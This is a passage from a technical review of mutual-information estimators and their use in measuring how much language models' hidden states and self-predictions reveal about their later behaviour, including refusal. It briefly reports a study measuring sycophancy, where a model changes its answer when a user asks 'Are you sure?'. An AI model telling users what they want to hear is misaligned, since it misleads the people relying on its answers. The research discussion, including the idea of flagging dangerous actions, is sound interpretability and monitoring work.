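With exact averages this is a lower bound. With averages over a sample it isn't strictly one, because the last term depends heavily on rare shuffled pairs with very high scores, which the sample may not contain. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider a critic that gives every real pair in the sample a score of $F$ and every shuffled pair a score of 0. The estimate is then $F$, which can be as large as we like. But a kind of shuffled pair with probability $1/N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in $N$ samples.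 If such pairs also score $F$, the true average of $e^T$ is at least $e^F/N$, and the bound is at most

$$F-\ln\frac{e^F}{N}=\ln N$$

The original MINE paper included a theorem that its estimates would be accurate with a moderate number of samples, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof.

InfoNCE gives the critic a multiple-choice test. For each $x_i$, the critic scores $K$ candidates, the real partner $y_i$ and the partners of $K-1$ other samples:

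$$I(X;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{e^{T(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{T(x_i,y_j)}}\right]$$

This is also a lower bound, and its estimates vary less than MINE's. But the fraction can't exceed $K$, so the estimate can't exceed $\ln K$. With 128 candidates, the maximum is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. For both methods, a low estimate may mean that there is little information or that the critic failed to detect what is there.

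### How much information a sample can certify

A better critic can't remove the limit. McAllester and Stratos consider every possible method that turns $N$ samples into a lower bound, where the bound must be correct with at least 99% probability whatever distribution the data come from. They prove that if $N$ is at least 50, then with at least 96% probability the method's result is no higher than

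$$2\ln N+5\ \text{ nats}$$

The proof uses the birthday paradox. Mutual information between discrete quantities is at most the entropy of either one, so a lower bound on the information is also a lower bound on the entropy. The proof compares a source that has an enormous number of outcomes, all very rare, with a second source that has only a large multiple of $N^2$ equally likely outcomes. A sample of $N$ from either source will probably contain no repeats, so the two samples look alike. The second source has an entropy of about $2\ln N$ plus a constant. A method that gives a valid lower bound for the second source must give a result below that, and it will give the same result for the first.

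A million samples can therefore certify at most about 33 nats (47 bits) of information, and each doubling of the sample raises the limit by 2 bits. A 100-token paragraph could plausibly have an entropy of 200 bits, at 2 bits per token. Certifying that much information about it would take about $10^{29}$ samples.

McAllester and Stratos explain that the theorem is unsurprising because data that look unpredictable may follow a rule that only a far better predictor would discover. A high lower bound on entropy would amount to a proof that no such predictor can exist. The theorem does not rule out estimates without a guarantee, or methods that assume something about the source. It is also not a problem when there is little information to find. With 1,000 samples the limit is about 27 bits, and a yes-or-no behaviour can contain at most 1 bit.

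### A difference of two log losses

McAllester and Stratos propose giving up the guarantee. Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, and a model's log loss is an upper bound on entropy. So they train one model to predict $X$ alone and another to predict $X$ from $Y$, and subtract:

$$I(X;Y)\approx L(X)-L(X\mid Y)$$

Each log loss is an ordinary average. As long as the model gives every outcome at least some minimum probability, the sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of samples $N$, even when the entropy is large. But the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because a poor first model makes the estimate too high and a poor second model makes it too low.

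They compared the method with critics on pairs of 128-dimensional variables whose mutual information they could calculate. Every estimator received 128 new samples at each of 3,000 training steps. These are some of the results, in nats:

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

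The test was favourable to all the methods because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one's settings using the true answer. The data were also simple, and the models in the last column had the correct bell-shaped form, although models with a slightly wrong form did about equally well.

They then applied the method to real text and got about 120 bits of mutual information for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. When they shuffled the pairs, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. True mutual information is never negative, so errors of a few bits remain.

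The difference of entropies is one of the generative estimators, which model the data themselves instead of learning to separate real pairs from shuffled ones. MINDE, a newer one, uses a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators. It adds noise to $X$ little by little and trains a network to estimate the score $s$, the direction in which the noisy data become more probable most quickly. The network makes this estimate with and without knowledge of $Y$. With suitable scaling, the estimate is half the average squared difference between the two scores, added up over the noising process:

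$$I(X;Y)\approx\frac12\int\mathbb{E}\,\big\|s(x_t\mid y)-s(x_t)\big\|^2\,dt$$

This isn't a bound either, because errors in the two scores can push the result up or down.

### Tests with known answers

Morawski and colleagues tested five critic-based estimators of predictive information, including MINE and InfoNCE. They used artificial sequences for which they could calculate the exact information between five past steps and the next ten. When the true value was 1 nat or less, all five estimators came within 0.07 nats of it. For one 20-dimensional sequence with a true value of 10 nats, the reported estimates ranged from 2.8 to 4.4 nats. None of the five overestimated in these tests.

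Morawski and colleagues describe the estimators as fairly accurate in low dimensions and worse as the input becomes more complex. But one of the largest errors came from a periodic sequence with a single number per step, where the true value was 12 nats and the estimates ranged from 1.7 to 4.5. Evidently, a large amount of information is enough to make the estimates inaccurate, even in few dimensions. The errors also carry over to the learning curve, which they compute from differences between estimates. In one experiment the curve was negative, which is impossible for a stationary source.

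*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) tested a wider range of methods and found "no universal winner" among nearest neighbours, critics and generative estimators. Nearest neighbours were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Critics stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when mutual information was low, but they couldn't reach high values. Generative estimators could, but they needed more data and tended to overestimate without it.

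Foresti and colleagues describe four causes of failure:

- The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the information. If $Y$ records which of $n$ equal segments a random point $X$ falls in, the mutual information is $\ln n$ nats, and it takes at least $n$ samples to see every segment.
- Rounding errors grow as well. For two bell-shaped variables with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$. This changes so steeply near $\rho=1$ that an error of one millionth in $\rho$, about the rounding error of ordinary single-precision numbers, matters greatly at around 6.6 nats.
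- Rare events can carry most of the information. Suppose a channel fails 99% of the time and otherwise transmits one of a million equally likely messages. About 95% of the mutual information comes from the 1% of cases in which a message gets through, and a small sample may contain none of them.
- Slight noise can destroy a lot of information. If two variables have a correlation of $1-10^{-9}$, they share about 10 nats. Adding noise with a millionth of their variance to each reduces this to about 6.6.

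The accuracy of an estimate also depends on the form of the data. On one 64-dimensional test, MINDE estimated the mutual information at about 100 nats, when the true value was 128. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each variable to have a uniform distribution, which leaves mutual information unchanged, the estimate fell to about 50.

### Compressing the data first

Foresti and colleagues got much more accurate estimates by compressing the data first. On raw images of handwritten digits, MINE was off by 0.40 nats when the true value was 2.3 nats. Its error was only 0.01 nats on more complex colour photographs that a separate network had reduced to 16 numbers each.

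Compression can go all the way to discrete codes. We assign each $x$ and each $y$ to one of a few categories, $C(x)$ and $C'(y)$, and count how often the categories occur together. By the data-processing inequality,

$$I\big(C(X);C'(Y)\big)\le I(X;Y)$$

so the information between the codes is a lower bound, as long as there are few enough categories for counting to work. McAllester and Stratos show that fine enough codes can come as close to the true value as we like, although the limit on what a sample can certify still applies. Researchers have used codes of this kind to study planning in language models.

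Abdelaleem and colleagues build compression into the estimator, using a critic that reduces $x$ and $y$ to $k$ numbers each and scores the pair using only those numbers. They split the data into training and test sets and track the estimate on each during training. The training estimate keeps rising as the critic starts to memorise the training data, while the test estimate rises and then collapses. They stop when the test estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point.

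They then increase $k$ until the estimate stops rising. To measure how the estimate depends on sample size, they split the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on every part. If the estimates fall on a straight line when plotted against the number of parts, they extend the line to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data. If the estimates fall on a curve, the protocol is to report that the estimation failed.

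The protocol works if a small number of hidden variables accounts for the relationship between $X$ and $Y$. In one test, ten such variables determined 500-dimensional $X$ and $Y$, and the protocol recovered almost exactly the true mutual information of 4 bits from 256 samples. When the relationship depended on 100 variables, it captured only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 variables, its estimate was far from the true value. Pairs of noisy images of the same digit share about 3.3 bits, and the protocol estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs.

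Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only bell-shaped distributions and that a straight line doesn't guarantee a correct estimate, because the critic may be too limited.

A more recent audit suggests that low-dimensional structure isn't always enough for accurate estimates. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi, 2026) tested three types of estimator on artificial data with 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions, similar to the hidden states of large models. The signal lay along a single direction. With about 7,000 samples, all three greatly underestimated the information. Yet their estimates were stable across training runs and ranked stronger and weaker signals correctly, so they could easily have looked trustworthy. A critic given the right direction in advance recovered over 93% of the information.

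In Abdelaleem and colleagues' 500-dimensional test, every dimension depended on the ten hidden variables. A single direction among thousands is probably harder to find, though Rahimimovassagh and colleagues say their control experiment doesn't prove this. Knowing the direction also reduced the critic's input to one dimension, which could have helped on its own.

The audit grew out of an earlier study in which they tested whether a protein language model, trained on protein sequences instead of text, loses information about complex interactions in its later layers. A first run suggested that it does. In a repeat with identical code, data and random seeds, the effect shrank from −0.107 to −0.017, and they reported that the finding had not replicated. For one layer, the same program gave a score of −0.064 on one machine and +0.623 on another.

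### What is easier for language models

Most of these difficulties arise because we only have samples from the source. With a language model, we can also compute the probability of every token it outputs. If we sample answers at temperature 1, their average negative log-probability estimates their entropy given the prompt. This estimate has no error from a badly fitting model, because the probabilities come from the same model that generated the answers.

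With a fixed list of $M$ equally likely prompts, we can estimate the information between prompt and answer without training anything. The overall probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities under all $M$ prompts, which takes $M$ runs of the model to compute. The mutual information is then the average of

$$\log_2\frac{p(b\mid P)}{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(b\mid P_m)}$$

over sampled answers $b$, where $P$ is the prompt that produced each one. The theorem of McAllester and Stratos is no obstacle here, because it applies to methods that have to work from samples alone. The result is at most $\log_2 M$, or about 10 bits for 1,000 prompts, since an answer can't reveal more than which prompt came before it.

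A language model can also produce as many new samples as we can pay for. Abdelaleem and colleagues criticise earlier tests that gave estimators new data at every training step, because scientists normally have a fixed dataset and have to worry about memorisation. With a language model, new data at every step is realistic. Still, no one can generate $10^{29}$ answers, and new answers don't guarantee a realistic variety of prompts.

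It helps most to ask about a simple property of the answer instead of its full text, such as whether it is a refusal. The entropy $H(B)$ of such a property is at most 1 bit, and a few thousand samples are enough to measure it accurately by counting. This removes one of the two upper bounds from the difference of entropies. If a predictor reads the hidden states and has a log loss of $L(B\mid H)$ on new prompts, then

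$$I(H;B)\ \ge\ H(B)-L(B\mid H)$$

and the result is a true lower bound, apart from sampling error. There is no need to model the distribution of the hidden states, because they serve only as the predictor's input.

For example, suppose a model refuses 30% of 10,000 test prompts, so the entropy of refusal is 0.88 bits. Suppose also that a predictor reading the hidden states has a log loss of 0.50 bits and never gives either outcome less than a 1% chance. Before allowing for sampling error, the hidden states then contain at least 0.38 bits about refusal. McAllester and Stratos's formula puts the sampling error in the log loss at no more than 0.09 bits with 95% confidence, and the error in the entropy is about 0.01 bits, so we can be fairly confident of at least 0.28 bits. Refusal is a discrete label computed from the answer, so the hidden states must contain at least as much information about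 the answer's full text.

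## How much do a model's hidden states reveal about what it will do later?

A predictor that reads hidden states gives a lower bound on the information they contain about the model's later output. The upper bound is the information that the text so far contains about that output, since the model computes its hidden states from that text.

Neither can predict the part of the later output that depends on random sampling. If a user asks a model to toss a coin and the model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each, its hidden states contain 0 bits about the result, because the sampling routine hasn't drawn the word yet.

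Hidden states that merely identify the text already reach the upper bound. It is more useful to ask how much of the prediction the network has already computed at a given point, and whether a simple method can extract the result.

### What an ideal observer would believe

For some artificial sources, we can calculate what a perfect predictor would infer and look for it in the network. A hidden Markov model is one such source. It moves at random between a few internal states and outputs a symbol at each move. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the internal state, which we call the source state because "hidden state" already means a network's activations.

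*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows these rules but starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first symbol is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random bit that happened to be 1. The observer therefore believes the next symbol will be a random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second symbol is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so the fixed 0 comes next and the observer knows the position in the cycle from then on.

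These probabilities for the source states are the observer's belief state. Write them as a row of numbers $\eta$, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the table of probabilities that the source prints $x$ while moving from one given source state to another. After seeing $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

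A belief state contains more information about the future than a forecast of the next symbol does. For example, an observer who has seen nothing, one who has seen 01 and one who has seen 10 all give the next symbol an even chance of being 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 for the observer who has seen 01, is 1 with probability 3/4 for the one who has seen 10, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for the one who has seen nothing. A predictor that stored only its forecast for the next symbol would treat these three cases alike and predict less accurately one step later. The belief state contains all the information that the past carries about the entire future, and once the observer has seen enough symbols, the belief states correspond to the source's causal states. A network whose hidden states encode the belief state therefore reaches the upper bound in a compact form.

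### The three-state experiment

The main experiment used a source called Mess3, which has three states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints the letter of the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

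An observer of this source is never certain which state it is in. After one letter A, the observer gives state A a probability of 85%, and after a second A, about 97%. If the second letter is B instead, the probabilities are about 36% for state A, 59% for B and 5% for C. Each such belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

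Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and hidden states of 64 numbers to predict the next letter, without showing it the source states. They then fitted a linear map from the final layer's hidden states to the ideal observer's beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs and refitted the map, it sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the original fit was not due to the hidden states having 64 numbers.

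The Mess3 result doesn't show whether the network stores more than its forecast for the next letter, because in Mess3 different beliefs always imply different forecasts. Shai and colleagues tested this with a source described earlier, in which two random bits determine the third. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the beliefs themselves (an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched the distances between next-bit forecasts (0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the hidden states of all layers, and the final layer had lost some distinctions that don't affect the next-bit forecast.

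Training on the next symbol gives a network information about the distant future because any difference between two beliefs may change the best forecast at some later step, and a network that has discarded the difference will then predict worse. A recurrent network passes a single state from step to step, so it provably must keep all of this information to predict perfectly. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so the same claim about transformers is a hypothesis, which the experiments support. The information also need not be in a form that a linear map can read. A transformer with hand-set weights predicts the two-random-bits source perfectly, but its hidden states do not represent the beliefs linearly.

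All of these beliefs are about the source, not the model's own future. But a well-trained model sampling at temperature 1 imitates its source, so the same numbers can also be used to predict its own output. The accuracy of those predictions depends on how closely the model imitates the source.

### From toy sources to real text

By July 2025, Simplex, a research organisation founded by two of the paper's authors, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, had extended the work in several directions, including how a transformer computes beliefs. Belief updating happens step by step, while attention, the part of a transformer that fetches information from earlier positions, handles all positions at once. Simplex calculated the best belief that could be formed by adding up a separate contribution from each earlier position. The hidden states after the first attention step matched this restricted belief well,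 though not perfectly, and later processing refined it.

Riechers and colleagues' account of in-context learning is part of this work. When training data mix several sources, the belief also covers which source is active. Some sources need infinitely many states when described as a hidden Markov model, but only a few numbers when described with the mathematics of quantum systems or of a still more general theory. Networks trained on such sources learned the compact description, though nothing physically quantum happens in them.

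Compactness matters because belief states quickly become too large to store. Five independent sources with three states each have 243 joint states, so storing a full joint belief takes 242 numbers, while storing a separate belief for each source takes only ten in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers trained on such a mixture used about ten dimensions, with a separate set for each source, although they had room for more. When the sources depended on each other slightly, the networks still began with separate beliefs, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later in training.

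Evidence from realistic text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write ordinary-looking documents while nudging its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at about one token in twenty the current direction switched to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on 400,000 of these documents. An ideal observer who knows the switching rule and the first model's probabilities can identify the current direction 76% of the time. A linear readout of the smaller model's hidden states identified it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

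A model can reach most of that score without learning how the direction changes. A control model, trained on documents in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 52% on the same test. The two models did equally well before the first change of direction in a document, when the switching rule doesn't help. The small difference between their scores is better evidence for belief updating than the first model's score alone.

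If a model wasn't trained on a planted variable, researchers have no known answer to check their findings against. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity looked like a mixture of three or more extremes, as a belief would. In five of 13 candidate groups, the mixture predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. This was true of none of the three randomly assembled groups. Levinson calls this result preliminary. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that unmodified models encode their forecasts along curved surfaces, but so far only for sequences of numbers.

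### Measuring how far ahead the hidden states reach

We can still compare the hidden states before an answer with later ones without an ideal observer. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) does this by compressing both into discrete codes and counting how often the codes occur together. The compressor is a network that turns a block of hidden states into a vector, replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, and approximately reconstructs the original block from that entry. The code is the entry's number in the list.

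In one task, the hidden states for a prompt come to 591,360 numbers on average, and the compressor reduces them to one of 256 codes. Each later final-layer state, which determines one output token, becomes one of 64 codes. That leaves 16,384 possible pairs of codes, few enough for counting to work with a large sample.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models of the size of GPT-3 Small, with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Some learned to predict only the next token and others to predict several upcoming tokens at once. For each model they measured the information between the prompt's code $Z_{\text{prompt}}$ and the code $Z_{\tau}$ of the state that determines the output token $\tau$ steps after the first one, and divided by the largest value in the same comparison:

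$$\frac{I(Z_{\text{prompt}};Z_{\tau})}{\max_n I(Z_{\text{prompt}};Z_{n})}$$

The first task was an artificial grammar, in which nearby tokens largely determine each other. The models continued sentences from their first 8 to 24 tokens. The information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. It fell just as rapidly in a larger model, with over 300 million parameters.

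The other task was to find a path through a network of numbered points, given as a shuffled list of connections. The path always ran from point 1 to point 2, and a correct path had four or six points including those two. For the short paths, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, although the model has to write the first one earlier. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. This is plausible because, in their puzzles, the goal is connected to only two points and the start to at least four. For the long paths, the information stayed fairly high across all four intermediate points.

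How far ahead the hidden states reveal a model's behaviour therefore depends on the task. The training method mattered less. Training on several tokens at once raised accuracy on long paths from 60% to 85% but did not consistently change the information measures.

### Information about answers the model doesn't give

Each path puzzle had two correct routes and at least one decoy that started at 1 but never reached the goal. For puzzles that the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much information the prompt's hidden states contained about the correct route it didn't use and about a decoy. These are the ratios, with the share of puzzles solved:

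| Training | Ratio, short paths | Solved, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Solved, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the hidden states contain information about unused correct answers. The routes share no intermediate points, so simple overlap can't explain this. But it doesn't show that the model weighs up both routes. A network that marks every point with a connection towards the goal would also favour the unused correct route over the decoy, without comparing the routes.

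The drop from short to long paths is hard to interpret because some of it may come from a change in method. The short-path measurement used a single code for each complete route, while the long-path measurement took the information about each point separately and averaged it.

One experiment on ordinary web text tested which earlier computations matter for the next token. It divided the context into blocks of 16 tokens and compared the codes for each block and layer of an eight-layer model with the code for the state that determines the next token. The latest block and the last layers had the most information about that state, and most of the latest block's information came from its final position. Older blocks and lower layers still had some.

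### Why only comparisons count

None of these results measures how many bits of information a model has about its future. The estimate depends on the number of codes used. With 64 codes for a later state, it can't exceed 6 bits, whatever the hidden states contain. The codes also lose much detail. For the prompts in the short-path task, the typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore make claims only about trends within one set-up, and say that they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

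To check that the compression preserves trends, they attached real hidden states to pairs of artificial variables with known mutual information. Estimates from the codes ranked the relationships correctly by strength, even when the hidden states that shared a label had nothing else in common. The estimates also came closer to the true values with more codes.

Dividing by the largest value hides how small the values may be. When they trained a two-layer network to predict later tokens of the grammar directly from the prompt's hidden states, it did clearly better than guessing only for the next token. They regard such predictors as unreliable because the score depends on how hard the target is. For example, anyone can predict a quantity that is always zero, even though no data contain information about it. This objection is valid for raw accuracy, but subtracting the predictor's log loss from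 the target's entropy resolves it. A constant has zero entropy, so the result is 0 bits.

### Predicting the next hidden state

Another approach is to ask how predictable the hidden states themselves are. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, insert an extra layer, called PHi, between the lower and upper parts of a network. At each position $t$, the layer turns the hidden state $h_t$ into a noisy code $z_t$, and the upper layers receive only what the layer can reconstruct from this code. A small built-in predictor also forecasts each code from the earlier ones. The PHi loss is the KL divergence between the distribution of the code given the hidden state and the forecast:

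$$L_{\text{PHi}}(t)=D\big(q(z_t\mid h_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})\big)$$

A high value means that the hidden state contains a lot that the earlier codes didn't predict. The noise keeps this value finite.

Training minimises the sum of the ordinary loss for predicting tokens and the PHi loss:

$$L(t)=-\log p(x_t\mid h'_1,\dots,h'_{t-1})+L_{\text{PHi}}(t)$$

where $h'$ is the reconstructed hidden state. The first term rewards the network for passing on whatever helps it predict tokens. The second makes it pay for anything unexpected that it passes on, so information with no use for later predictions tends to disappear.

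On average, the PHi loss splits in the same way as a log loss does, with $X_{\le t}$ for the text up to position $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{PHi}}(t)]=I(Z_t;X_{\le t}\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1})+\text{the predictor's average error}$$

The first part of the loss is the information that the new code takes from the text that the earlier codes didn't carry. A high loss can therefore reflect a lot of new information or a weak predictor. Herrmann and colleagues also averaged the PHi loss over the code's 768 numbers, instead of summing it, for the models they trained from scratch. This makes the penalty much weaker than it would be under the formula. The values are useful for comparing tasks but are not counts of bits.

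### Four tasks, one of them demanding

Herrmann and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer, and a recurrent network for comparison, on a mixture of four kinds of sequence. The first kind consisted of ten fixed strings. The second came from ten fixed automata, simple machines that move between states and print a token at each move. The networks could memorise both the strings and these automata. The third kind came from a new automaton each time, so the networks had to work out its rules from the examples in the context. The fourth consisted of random tokens.

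The ordinary loss was lowest for the memorised material, higher for new automata and highest for random tokens. It reflects how random the sequences are but doesn't measure how much the network has to compute. The PHi loss was high only for new automata. Random tokens are impossible to predict, but nothing in them helps predict later tokens, so there is little benefit in passing information on, and the codes stay predictable.

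They then tested whether harder automata give higher values. They measured an automaton's complexity as the number of bits needed to write it down. If it has $n$ states and $m$ possible moves and uses $v$ tokens out of a vocabulary of $V$, the complexity is

$$C=\log_2\binom{V}{v}+m\,(2\log_2 n+\log_2 v)$$

The first term specifies which tokens the automaton uses. Each move then needs a starting state, a destination and a token, so eight moves with four states and four tokens take 48 bits. Across 1,000 new automata, the correlation between complexity and PHi loss was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.43) after controlling for the ordinary loss. The relationship is clear but accounts for only about 14% of the remaining variation.

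### The PHi layer in Llama

Herrmann and colleagues also inserted a PHi layer into Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and trained only the new layer. The layer made the model's predictions worse when it was placed in the lower part of the network. It did little harm and separated the tasks best when placed after layers 18 to 24. PHi loss was higher for unfamiliar fiction and private computer code than for multiplication tables, well-known software licences or shuffled words.

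Harder mathematics problems also tended to have a higher PHi loss, but the correlation, though statistically significant, was only 0.079. For school-level word problems, the researchers paired a correct solution by the model with an incorrect one to the same problem. Choosing the solution with the higher PHi loss gave the correct one significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Choosing the one with the lower ordinary loss was right 71% of the time. PHi loss still predicted correctness after controlling for ordinary loss, so the two measures contain different information.

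On a harder set of problems, the ordinary loss was almost useless for choosing the correct solution, with an accuracy of about 52%, but the PHi loss still helped. It helped most on difficult problems where the more probable solution was wrong. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model gives higher probability to solutions that are too simple, and that correct ones take more work. They found no link between PHi loss and correctness on easy problems where the more probable solution was wrong.

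A follow-up, *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on the link with correctness. The researchers describe the PHi layer as sometimes unstable to train and very sensitive to where it is placed. They replace it with the KL divergence between a model's full forecast of the next token and the forecast of a small, shallow module. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, this divergence was again higher for harder mathematics problems. But correct solutions now tended to have the lower value, and picking the solution with the lower value gave the correct one in 67% of pairs. The researchers suggest that some models oversimplify their reasoning and others overcomplicate it. Both the model and the measure changed between the studies, so it is unclear which reversed the result.

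### Demanding work makes hidden states less predictable

These experiments suggest a problem with measuring self-knowledge by how well a model predicts its own hidden states. The hidden states were easiest to predict when the model recited memorised text or read random tokens, and hardest when it had to work out the rules of something new. If we ranked models by this measure, one that only recites licences would rank above one that solves unfamiliar problems.

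Hidden states that are hard to predict aren't a reliable sign of ability either. When Herrmann and colleagues showed a transformer random strings that each appeared twice, the PHi loss rose because the network had to pass on the first copy to predict the second, even though copying a string is a simple task by most standards. The repeated tokens were easy to predict while the hidden states were not, the reverse of what happened with random tokens.

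The predictor in a PHi layer is an extra component that researchers add and train to make predictions from the model's internal codes. An outsider with access to the hidden states could train a similar one.

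## How well do models predict their own answers, and how many bits is that?

A model can also predict its own answers in words. Most such experiments follow a design that Binder and colleagues circulated in 2024 and published in 2025. The model predicts one property of a short answer that it gives in a separate run, such as the answer's second character, its first word or whether it is the more wealth-seeking of two options. The answer might continue a sentence, name the next animal in a list or choose an option in a multiple-choice question.

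### Training a model to predict itself

Models were initially poor at predicting their own answers, so Binder and colleagues trained each one further (fine-tuned it) on about 30,000 examples. Each example paired a question about how the model would answer a prompt with the correct reply, taken from the model's actual answer. The training examples came from six sets of prompts and the test questions from six different sets, but both covered the same properties of the answers. For instance, a model might learn to predict the second character of its answer when asked for the next country in a list, and then be tested on doing the same for animals.

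They compared the results with a simple baseline, which is to guess the most common answer to that type of question every time. Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. After training, GPT-4o beat it for some properties but not for others, such as the third word of its answer. These are the average accuracies on the new sets of prompts:

| Model | Predicting itself, before training | Predicting itself, after training | Another model predicting it, after training |
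|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Part of the rise with training came from models learning to answer rather than refuse. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong prediction.

The last column is more informative, because trained models almost always answered. It shows cross-prediction, in which a second model learns from the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More examples didn't close the gap. In tests with 1,000 to 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.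 *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) counts even an internal simulation of the answer as privileged access, but it is disputed whether the gap shows any such access.

### Predictions after a change in behaviour

Binder and colleagues then took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no hypothetical questions, so the model never saw a correct prediction of its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

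The published version breaks this down by property. Predictions of the first word matched the new behaviour in 43.6% of cases and the old in 22.5%. The difference was much smaller for the third character, at 24.9% against 18.3%. For the ethical questions, the figures were 76.0% and 24.0%. These add up to 100% because the property has only two values and the test used only prompts where it had changed, so a prediction that missed the new behaviour had to match the old.

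Training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives, which would make them easier to guess. To control for this, the researchers resampled the prompts so that the answers had similar entropy before and after training. The predictions still matched the new behaviour more often than the old.

### Long answers and sycophancy

The method failed when the answer was long. Models couldn't beat the baseline when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of an explanation, or whether a film review would be positive. Running the model would answer any of these questions. Binder and colleagues concede that this is also true of their successful tasks, and that the tasks have no practical use in themselves.

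The result was different for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Llama 70B was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?", compared with 50% for always guessing the most common answer. But GPT-4o, after training on examples of Llama's behaviour, was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama, so an outsider could learn to predict Llama about as well as Llama predicted itself.

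### From accuracy to bits

Accuracies are hard to compare across properties because some properties are easier to guess than others. Mutual information between the model's statement $S$ and its behaviour $B$ corrects for this. If 80% of a model's answers are even numbers, a model that always predicts "even" is right 80% of the time, but its statement never varies, so the mutual information is 0 bits.

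Now suppose the answers are evenly split between odd and even, and the predictions are again right 80% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. The answer has 1 bit of uncertainty before the prediction. Afterwards, the 20% chance that the prediction is wrong leaves 0.722 bits, so the prediction carries 0.278 bits of information about the answer.

Errors in one direction change the figure again. All four predictors below are right about 80 answers in 100:

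| Actual answers | Predictions | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 80 even, 20 odd | Always "even" | 0 bits |
| 80 even, 20 odd | "Odd" for all 20 odd answers and for 20 of the even ones | 0.322 bits |
| 50 even, 50 odd | Ten errors in each direction | 0.278 bits |
| 50 even, 50 odd | "Even" for all 50 even answers and for 20 of the odd ones | 0.396 bits |

The predictor in the second row is informative because it is always right when it predicts "even". Someone who wanted to catch every odd answer could check only the 40 cases where it predicts "odd", instead of all 100. This would matter a lot if "odd" stood for a dangerous action, but the predictor's accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit.

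To calculate these figures, we need the full table of how often each prediction occurred with each outcome:

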